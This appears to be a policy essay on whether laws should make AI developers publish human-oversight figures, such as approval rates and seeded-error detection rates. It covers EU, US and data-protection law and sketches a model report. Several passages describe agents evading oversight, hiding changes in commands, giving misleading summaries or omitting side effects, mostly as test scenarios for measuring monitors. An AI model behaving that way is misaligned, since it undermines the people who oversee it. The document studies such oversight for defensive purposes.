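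The same article does require organisations that use AI to identify people from recorded footage, as police forces do, to report on that use to the authorities every year. Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border agencies. An authority that received these reports could ask how often the reviewers rejected a match, which would be one measure of user oversight, but the Act doesn't specifically require that figure.

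The most promising way to obtain oversight figures is through the European Commission's *Article 72*, which covers monitoring after a system goes on the market. The supplier must systematically collect and analyse data that let it evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. A regulator could reasonably argue that a supplier can't know whether people can oversee its system effectively without some evidence of how well they do it in practice. The bank could provide its override rate, or the two companies could run a seeded-error test.

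A supplier would probably answer that Article 14 regulates design. On that reading, a system complies if it gives officers the information and controls they need, even if some of them accept every score without checking it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that there are no clear standards yet for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether overseers recognise their own automation bias, and that compliance tests are likely to be complex. Without such standards, the regulator would have trouble proving that the supplier collected too little data.

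The European Commission could settle part of this dispute by asking for detection rates in its template for monitoring plans. It must adopt guidance that includes the template by 2 September 2027. But the plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which suppliers keep for the authorities, so the figures wouldn't automatically reach the public.

### Later dates, and a separate code for general models

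None of these duties applies to the bank yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 (the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The monitoring template should therefore arrive about three months before the first suppliers need it, and a full year of figures under Article 72 couldn't exist before the end of 2028.

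General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have had their own EU rules since August 2025. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. For the most capable models, the code requires developers to assess serious risks, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of these risks, so a developer may have to discuss how closely people supervise its agents. The code doesn't require any specific metric for this, such as an approval rate or a detection rate. Developers must publish summaries of their reports only if this is necessary to address the risks.

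A single EU country would have less freedom to add its own reporting duty, because the AI Act is meant to give companies one set of rules across the Union. The simplest ways to add the duty at the European level are through the Article 72 template or a revision of the code.

### What American laws ask for

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. When they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report on matters such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Because the report is due by the time the model is released, it can't include figures on how the public used it. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model used inside the company evading oversight by the developer's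 own staff.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee these developers. Both laws deal with catastrophic harm, so neither would cover a million people accepting slightly wrong tax advice.

California's SB 243, a narrower law, comes closer in form. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support, must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A state office will publish the data. The count measures what the company did rather than how users oversee outputs, but the law shows that a legislature can require companies to count events in private chats while forbidding them to identify users in their reports.

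In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI. No bill in any country appears to require developers to report how often users check, correct or reject outputs.

Some federal officials have tried to limit state laws like these. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. A national standard could include oversight figures, or it could just prevent states from requiring them.

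### When can a state make a company publish facts?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. How much a state has to prove depends on the kind of speech it wants to compel:

| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates the content of non-commercial speech | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
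| Intermediate scrutiny | Most laws on commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law that advances it without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The law compels commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

The third test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could make him add the missing fact. States usually win under this test and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so much of the fight over a disclosure law is about which test applies.

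California lost such a fight over AB 587, a 2022 law on social media. Twice a year, companies had to tell the state whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts in each category they had flagged, removed and restored on appeal. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

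The appeals court held that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they didn't advertise anything and would force each company to reveal its opinion on contested political questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. When California defended the law as a mere transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They applied strict scrutiny and found the law broader than its purpose required. The law could, for example, have required companies to tell consumers whether they moderated a category of content without making them define it.

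The ruling blocked the requirement to report statistics along with the one to report definitions, because AB 587 made companies sort the numbers into the disputed categories. But the judges contrasted AB 587 with a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" on moderation without mentioning controversial topics, and they didn't decide whether California could require plainer disclosures. In February 2025 the state settled with X, agreeing not to enforce the provisions on content categories and to pay legal fees.

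New York had already adopted a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024. Engadget's *X sues New York over hate speech disclosure law* reports that X sued again in June 2025, the week the law was due to take effect. This time X lost at the first stage, when Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026. He rejected X's argument that the law unconstitutionally forced it to disclose "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel (2026)). X can appeal.

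New York is in a different federal circuit, whose appeals court has been more receptive to such laws. In *Volokh v. James*, the Second Circuit considered an earlier New York law on how social media networks handle complaints about hateful conduct. It concluded in 2025 that if the law was read narrowly, the relaxed *Zauderer* test would apply and the law would survive. It asked New York's highest court which reading was right. That court chose the narrow reading in June 2026, which will probably save the law, according to *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (Mann and Polster, 2026).

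The law professor Eric Goldman sees a wider trend in the same direction. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), he observes that the Supreme Court increasingly signals that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial. If the Court adopts that view, the Ninth Circuit will lose its main reason for striking down AB 587's reporting requirement. For now, the same reporting duty could survive in New York and fail in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

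### A ruling on statistics about users

The closest precedent for user-oversight metrics is California's SB 976, a law on children's use of social media that is less well known than AB 587. It required platforms to publish each year how many minors used them, how many of those minors had parental consent for personalised feeds, and how many had certain protective settings on or off. These counts are effectively settings metrics.

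A federal judge blocked the requirement on December 31, 2024, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). California argued that the counts were factual and uncontroversial. The judge didn't dispute that, but held that *Zauderer* covers only commercial speech. The counts weren't advertisements, and the platforms had no economic reason to publish them. They also wouldn't help consumers compare features or learn much about how the companies ran their platforms, since "the disclosures report how users behave".

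The judge therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the requirement failed. California wanted to protect children, but the judge saw no reason why publishing the number of minors on a platform would reduce their use of it, or why statistics on parental consent would encourage parents to refuse it.

This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The Ninth Circuit was stricter on a related point when it considered other parts of SB 976 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). The law required platforms to hide from children, by default, the number of likes on posts. The trial judge had doubted that displaying the count was expressive, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the requirement as it applied to the platforms in the case, so even a bare number can evidently receive strong protection in that circuit.

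An approval rate has the weaknesses that made the SB 976 counts fail in court. It describes users' behaviour, and a challenger could cite the careful and careless users with identical 97.2% rates to argue that publishing it achieves nothing. A detection rate from a seeded-error test is the most informative metric and probably also the safest in court. It partly measures how well the product warns people, as a crash test measures a car, and buyers would want to know it.

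### Are oversight statistics facts or judgements?

Even if a court treats the figures as commercial speech, the state must show that they are factual and uncontroversial. It has a good argument for a count of clicks, because no political dispute depends on whether a log records "accept" or "reject". Anthropic has also published approval rates in posts about auto mode, a specific product it wants people to use. That looks a lot like commercial speech, and it brings Anthropic close to Zauderer's position. A state could require any company that advertises an oversight figure to publish the definition, the sample and later results. But companies could avoid this duty by not advertising any figures.

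Litigation over California's climate laws suggests that courts may be more willing to let states require companies to report numbers than narratives. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on companies' financial risks from climate change. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during an appeal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025)) but left SB 253 in force. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges explored where to draw the line between standardised data and the judgement that a risk report requires (FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*).

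Companies could reply that most oversight figures are on the wrong side of that line. To report how often users "reviewed" an output, a developer must decide whether asking "are you sure?" counts as a review. Stanford's researchers interpreted one number from Claude conversations in two opposite ways. If a state's definition required OpenAI to report that 70% of its users "failed to verify" medical answers, OpenAI could object that the law made it criticise its own customers in the government's words. The Ninth Circuit objected similarly to AB 587, which made companies describe their practices in language the state prescribed.

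But a number can't become a protected opinion merely because it depends on definitions. Emissions figures and company profits also depend on rules about what to count. AB 587 was vulnerable because its categories were politically divisive, unlike a category such as "accepted a shell command". The companies' objection becomes stronger, though, as a metric relies less on recorded actions and more on a classifier's view of what users were thinking. A law could reduce the risk by requiring neutral labels and letting companies add their own explanation. It should also avoid sorting the figures by contested subjects. A separate rate for answers about elections or vaccines might interest researchers, but it would invite the argument that defeated AB 587.

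The first American court to consider a disclosure law for AI developers mostly sided with the state. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). He accepted that the information could help people decide whether to trust a model, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. An oversight figure could serve that purpose at least as well. But according to Lawfare, Bernal examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

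### Does counting checks in chats need its own legal basis in Europe?

European data protection law creates a different problem because it regulates how a company produces the figure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. If a developer uses a model to check whether someone asked for a source in a chat about their divorce, the developer has used personal data, even if it shares only a total.

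The developer already has a legal basis for processing a user's data to answer their question. It is less clear whether it needs another to count how often users check its answers. Article 5 of the GDPR treats statistics as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided it applies safeguards such as removing identities. The regulation's preamble adds that compatible uses need no separate legal basis, but the preamble isn't binding, and a cautious developer would still identify one. The usual choice is "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to weigh its reasons against the users' rights. Privacy-preserving analysis, in which people see only totals for large groups, helps the developer meet that test.

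Legitimate interests aren't enough to justify processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life. Chats contain plenty of this data, and a regulator would especially want to know whether people check answers to medical questions. The GDPR allows sensitive data to be used for statistics, but only on a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards. Unlike voluntary reporting, an EU reporting duty could therefore give developers both a legal obligation to produce the figures and the authority to analyse sensitive chats for that purpose. A Californian duty couldn't do this for European users, because the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU or member state law. A developer subject to a Californian duty might have to leave Europeans out of its chat statistics.

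Permission logs also raise a consent issue, because Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer. The EU's ePrivacy rules generally require consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless that is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Running an approved command meets that test, but sending the AI developer a record for a public report may not. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules when White & Case reviewed the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026.

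At work, a log of how users oversee outputs also shows an employer how each person behaves. A programmer who approves 400 prompts in a day might worry more about a manager's reaction than about a regulator's. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff, and the AI Act lets member states keep rules that protect workers more strongly. Developers could avoid most of this problem by removing users' names and employers from the log before analysing it.

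### Customers' confidential data and trade secrets

When a law firm uses Claude through the API, the conversations contain its clients' secrets. Under EU law, the developer generally handles personal data in such cases as the firm's processor, so it may use the data only as the firm instructs and can't decide on its own to analyze the chats for a public report. But the GDPR allows a processor to go beyond a customer's instructions when EU or national law requires it, so a statutory reporting duty could override the contract. Firms might then move their most sensitive work to models on their own servers.

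A published average rarely reveals what any one customer does, but it can if the group is small. For example, if only one Danish hospital uses the product, a separate approval rate for Danish hospitals is that hospital's rate. A minimum group size would protect the hospital, but it would also keep the rate out of the report.

Developers can also claim trade secrets of their own. In its lawsuit over AB 2013, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its training datasets are valuable because they aren't public (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that such property can include trade secrets. But the Court found no taking where the company had submitted its data knowing the government could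 disclose them. Judge Bernal accepted that training data might be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown its own data were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'.

An approval rate reveals much less than a list of training data. Competitors can't build a better model by knowing that users accept 97% of prompts, a figure Anthropic has already disclosed. The totals behind the percentage are more sensitive. If a company reported 300 million prompts in one quarter and 450 million in the next, its rivals would learn that activity had grown by half. To hide the total, the company could report the rate for a random sample of a million prompts. If users refused 3% of the sample, the margin of error would be only about 0.03 percentage points.

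Details of how a safety classifier decides what to block deserve more protection, since attackers could use them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Institute for Law & AI says such provisions make claims for compensation less likely but can undercut transparency. A developer with an embarrassing detection rate would have a reason to call it a trade secret, so a reporting law would have to list the figures that companies may never redact.

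## What forms could a reporting duty take?

Legislators have at least five options. They could impose no duty, promote a voluntary common standard, collect confidential reports, require public reports on a common template, or make companies run seeded-error tests and publish the results. A law could combine several of these. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Option | What people learn | Ease of gaming | Privacy risk | Cost | Legal risk |
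|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Whatever companies choose to publish | Very easy | Low | Very low | None |
| Voluntary standard | Comparable figures from companies that join | Easy, because weak performers can stay out | Low | Low | Very low |
| Confidential reports | Details for the regulator, little for the public | Moderate | Moderate, because detailed records leave the company | Moderate | Moderate |
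| Public template | Comparable figures on settings and clicks | Easy if it covers only clicks | Low for clicks, higher for chats | Moderate | High in California, lower in the EU |
| Seeded-error tests | How often users catch known errors | Hard if outsiders choose the errors | Low with recruited testers | High | Moderate, and untested in court |

### Waiting, or agreeing on a voluntary standard

The best argument for having no duty yet is that there is no agreed way to measure user oversight. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for NIST, the US standards agency, and drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI after its release, and how people interact with these systems seemed to be one of the less explored areas. Some raised Goodhart's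 law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If legislators chose a metric today, they might choose a bad one, and companies would then spend years improving their scores on it.

But participants also said that some organisations have incentives to hide information that is useful to society but unflattering to them. Better measurement won't remove those incentives. Rao and colleagues set out to document such problems, not to recommend a law. Opponents of a duty would find more support in Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who concluded that mandated disclosure usually fails.

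Opponents might also cite Anthropic, which advised policymakers in a February 2026 study that it was "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". But that advice concerns rules for how users oversee agents, such as a law making programmers approve every command. A law requiring Anthropic to publish how often programmers approve commands would still leave them free to work as they like.

Anthropic's reasoning arguably supports collecting more evidence. It objected that compulsory approvals would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and said the focus should be on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, which someone would have to measure. Anthropic also urged other developers to invest in monitoring after release, and pointed out that its own figures exist only because it chose to build the means to collect them. It did not ask for a law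 requiring others to do the same. Its warning does apply to badly designed reports, however, because a report that counted approvals as oversight and ignored interruptions would give companies a reason to bring back the approval prompts that Anthropic wants to avoid.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the media and technology regulator IMDA, is close to a voluntary standard. It advises organisations that deploy agents to audit human oversight regularly. It recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. IMDA added the tracking advice in May 2026, in a version that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

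These figures are for internal use. An organisation with a low override rate can investigate whether its staff are approving actions without checking them or the agent rarely makes mistakes, but a reader of a published table can't. IMDA's override rate also includes actions that people modified, so it isn't simply the reverse of Anthropic's approval rate. A common standard would have to settle such differences before anyone could compare companies.

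The Chinese technology company Tencent contributed a case study on its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit a file, run a shell command or fetch a web page. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, and can ask again if a command resembles one the user has allowed but looks suspicious. Tencent disclosed these default settings in useful detail but gave no figures on what users do with them.

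Three other large developers, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues note that both those commitments and the G7's code of conduct call for transparency reports. These commitments concern reporting on models in general, so they don't show whether the companies would accept a duty to report on user oversight.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

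A duty to report confidentially would suit figures too sensitive or too easily misread to publish. Stein and Dunlop, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, want governments to compel monitoring and reporting after release, with some sensitive information going only to specific regulators. They point to card companies, which continuously give Britain's statistics office anonymised payment data that it then makes public for economic research. An AI company could similarly send a regulator its permission logs with names removed, and the regulator could publish totals.

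Stein and Dunlop also warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom. A regulator could reduce that danger by collecting records of clicks and having the company itself count behaviours in chats.

A regulator can learn about human oversight by asking organisations directly. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how this can happen within a single hiring round, when a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects low-scoring candidates with a click.

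An overall review rate wouldn't show that difference. Suppose a manager reads 100 promising applications and rejects another 900 unread. The log would show a human decision on all 1,000, though the manager read only 10% of them. The ICO found the problem by examining how employers worked, and published its findings so that others could learn from them. If a regulator kept such findings to itself, the public couldn't tell whether it had acted on them.

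Public reports on a common template would let outsiders judge both the companies and the regulator. Bommasani and colleagues designed such a template for AI models, and Stein and Dunlop published a mock-up of a report on what happens after release. US Representatives Donald Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced a bill that would require companies to publish standardised information about large models and let the Federal Trade Commission decide the contents. Each of these proposals would stop companies from choosing what to report, though none centres on user oversight.

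A template can only standardise the evidence that companies have, though. If the template relies on logs, readers will get comparable approval rates but no detection rates, which require a test.

### Green's argument for testing first

The strongest academic case for such tests comes from Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School. Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shirk responsibility for them.

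Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work until somebody shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence for its proposed form of oversight. Researchers would test that oversight in the laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the practitioners who would do the job. The public would review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Afterwards, it would monitor how often people overrode the algorithm and with what results.

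Instead of requiring a report from every developer, a narrower duty could require a company to publish tests of its human review only if it relied on that review as a safeguard, for instance in a safety plan or a sales pitch to a hospital. Anthropic's approval prompts would have had trouble passing such a test, since testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The duty would also have to cover whatever replaces the human. Otherwise, a company could avoid testing by removing the approval step and calling the result automation.

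Green wrote about governments, and part of his plan wouldn't work for AI developers. Citizens have a claim to approve an algorithm that decides their benefits, but nobody could hold a public consultation on every update to a coding tool. A single test before adoption also wouldn't be enough for products whose default settings change within months.

Green's concern about workload does apply here. He told the Financial Times that the people who oversee an algorithm such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A test in which someone sees five prompts in an hour would be a poor guide to how a programmer handles a hundred. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine a related problem with agents. Because agents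 act quickly across many systems, a small mistake can cascade through a workflow. Tests of approval prompts should therefore be paired with tests of whether users can stop an agent in time once it has started.

### Airports already test people with planted threats

Planting errors in live work is routine in airport security. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) displays fictional guns and explosives on X-ray images of real baggage to see whether screeners notice them. TSA's *Threat Image Projection* says screeners face these tests daily and the agency uses the results to evaluate individuals and plan training. Britain has gone further towards a legal duty. Its national aviation security programme includes a regulated provision of such tests for cabin baggage. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection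 (TIP)* says the company has supported this provision for over 20 years.

The ICO's *Human review*, which is guidance for organisations whose staff review AI decisions, lists something similar, "mystery shopping", as an option to consider. An organisation would give a reviewer deliberately misleading information when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO puts more weight on record-keeping. It expects a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and a test plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size and target accuracy. Organisations should report the test results to senior management and key stakeholders, not to the public.

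A publication duty would need a standard test, because detection rates depend heavily on the test's design. In a browser game about approving an agent's commands, players missed about a third of the threats over some 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The players were presumably looking for threats because the game was about them, whereas Anthropic's testers didn't know what the study measured. The game's author also accepted that several prompts were ambiguous, because the danger depended on files the player couldn't see. A company that wrote its own test could choose obvious threats and warn people to expect them, which could make its users look several times as careful as another company's.

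A poster for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, published by AI Village, shows in more detail what a standard test could include. The researchers plant misbehaviour ranging from hidden changes in a command's settings to misleading summaries and side effects the agent doesn't mention. They count how often operators catch it and how often they flag clean requests. They also compare ordinary confirmation with a design that makes operators first type what they expect the agent to do. A regulator could use such comparisons to learn which confirmation prompts work, as well as which companies score badly.

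### Who should report?

Rao and colleagues list who should be responsible for monitoring as an open question. For user oversight, the best candidate to report is usually the company that designs the screen where people approve or reject an action. For Claude Code, that company is Anthropic. If another company builds a coding tool on Claude, that company should report, because Anthropic would be guessing about someone else's product.

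Deployers also see checks that happen outside the product, such as a second doctor's review of a diagnosis. But requiring every clinic and law firm to publish a report would produce thousands of tiny samples. It would make more sense for large deployers in high-stakes fields to answer a regulator's questions, and for product makers to publish reports. IMDA advises organisations to ask their suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data. If public reports included detection rates, a hospital wouldn't have to negotiate for them separately.

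The law would also need a size threshold. User numbers are easy to understand, and the DSA uses them, but a product for 3,000 surgeons may matter more than a joke generator with 50 million users. Revenue, which California uses in SB 53, has the same weakness. Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. A law could consider both size and field by requiring public reports from products with many users and confidential ones from smaller products in listed fields. It should count all versions of a product together, so that a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting one product into several.

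A reporting duty is harder to apply to models that other people run themselves. One participant in the NIST workshops said that models released for download are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A software company that builds a downloaded model into a product can report like any other product maker. A hospital that runs one on its own servers is both product maker and deployer, and could report to the health regulator. The model's developer could help by publishing a standard set of planted errors for others to use. Collecting reports from individuals who run models at home would be impractical, so the published figures would always omit them.

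### What one entry could look like

The example entry below is for an imaginary coding agent. All the figures are invented, but the margins of error are calculated from the sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and period | Coding agent, individual plans, April to June 2027 |
| Default setting | An automated check reviews each action; no change during the period |
| High-consequence actions that reached a person | 30% (±1 percentage point) |
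| High-consequence actions that the automated check blocked | 15% (±1 point) |
| High-consequence actions that ran without a person's approval | 55% (±1 point) |
| How the company sampled actions | One high-consequence action from each of 8,000 randomly chosen users |
| Detection rate for dangerous requests | 38.6%, or 412 of 1,067 (±2.9 points) |
| Safe requests that the same people refused | 4.0%, or 43 of 1,067 (±1.2 points) |
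| How the company ran the test | 1,067 paid programmers, each with one planted request at a random moment and one randomly chosen safe request; an outside laboratory chose the dangerous commands |

The regulator would have to define "high-consequence". It could start with the list in IMDA's framework of actions that should require approval, which includes permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The definition must not depend on whether the product asked for approval.

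In the specimen, people catch 38.6% of the dangerous requests they see, but only 30% of high-consequence actions reach anybody. If dangerous actions reach people as often as other high-consequence actions do, human approval stops about 12% of them:

share stopped by people = share that reaches a person × detection rate = 0.30 × 0.386 ≈ 0.12

Publishing both figures makes them harder to game. A company could raise its detection rate by showing people only the most obvious dangers, but then fewer high-consequence actions would reach them. The entry should also give the automated check's detection rate on the same dangerous commands, because most of the remaining protection depends on that check.

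Taking one action from each user prevents a few heavy users from dominating the sample. The result describes what happens to a typical user's actions rather than to all actions combined, so every company would have to sample the same way. Each product with a different default would need its own entry.

### What the tests would cost

The number of people a test needs depends on the margin of error:

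n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here n is the number of people, p is the detection rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The formula gives the largest number when p is 50%, because people's results then vary most. At that rate, a margin of 3 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,067 people. If the true rate were 13.6%, about 500 people would be enough, but a company can't know the rate before it runs the test.

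Anthropic tested 1,053 people, almost exactly the number needed for one product and one type of task. A company with three products and four types of task would need 12 tests and about 12,800 people. At an assumed $100 per person, one round would cost about $1.3 million. Accepting a wider margin of error, 5 percentage points, would reduce this to 385 people per test and about $460,000 in total.

Large developers could easily afford this testing, but a small company might not be able to. A company with only 3,000 users would need to test about 790 of them, more than a quarter, to get a margin of error of 3 percentage points. For small products, a regulator could accept wider margins or pool several years of results.

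Even 1,067 people per test would be too few for fine comparisons. If two companies' results each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.2 points, so a regulator shouldn't rank a company with 41% above one with 38%. Splitting one test into early and late prompts also widens the margin to about 4.2 points for each half.

Companies could save money by giving each person several planted requests, but they would learn less from each one. If 267 people each face four, the company gets 1,068 answers, but a person who misses one danger is more likely to miss the next. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the sample is only about as precise as one answer each from 560 people, and the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to about 4.1. People who notice the first planted request may also start looking for more.

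These margins cover only chance. Hiring more testers wouldn't reduce the difference between paid testers and programmers working on their own code.

### Is it fair to plant errors in real work?

Testing people in their real work would address that difference, but it raises problems that airports mostly avoid. Airport screeners are employed mainly to find threats, and their employer has an obvious reason to test them. A programmer who pays for a coding tool hasn't agreed to be tested by its vendor. Companies should therefore ask for consent in advance, although people who agree may be more careful than those who decline.

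The test also has to be harmless. Suppose an agent wants to list the files in a folder, and the tool instead displays a command that would delete a database. A programmer who clicks yes deletes nothing, but hasn't approved the real command either, because the tool never showed it. The tool must then discard the click, explain the test and ask again about the real command. This takes only a few seconds, but it would be irritating in the middle of an urgent repair, so users need a way to pause the tests.

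Quick feedback also helps users tell planted dangers from real ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a system that tells airport screeners when they have caught or missed a planted image. It also gives feedback when a screener raises an alarm over a bag with no planted image, which could contain a real threat. A coding tool needs to make the same distinction, because some users who get used to planted dangers may dismiss a real one as another test and click yes to get rid of the prompt.

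Such tests may also make people more vigilant. Airports use them partly for this reason, because real threats are so rare that screeners get worse at noticing them. The extra vigilance could raise the published detection rate, however. A company could limit this effect by testing only a small random group of volunteers, but the others would then miss the benefit.

Employers could also use the results against their staff. The TSA evaluates individual screeners this way, and a manager might want to do the same with programmers. A reporting law needs only totals, so it could prohibit AI companies from giving individual results to employers. Without that protection, people would have good reason to refuse consent.

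For some work, planting errors would be wrong even with the user's consent. A false warning in a coding tool wastes a little time, but a false diagnosis could lead a doctor to treat a patient before the system reveals the test, and the patient hasn't agreed to that risk. Recruited doctors could instead review realistic past cases, so that no patient's care depends on the answer. Programmers could work on copies of their own projects, so that they know the code and have some reason to care about it without putting the original at risk.
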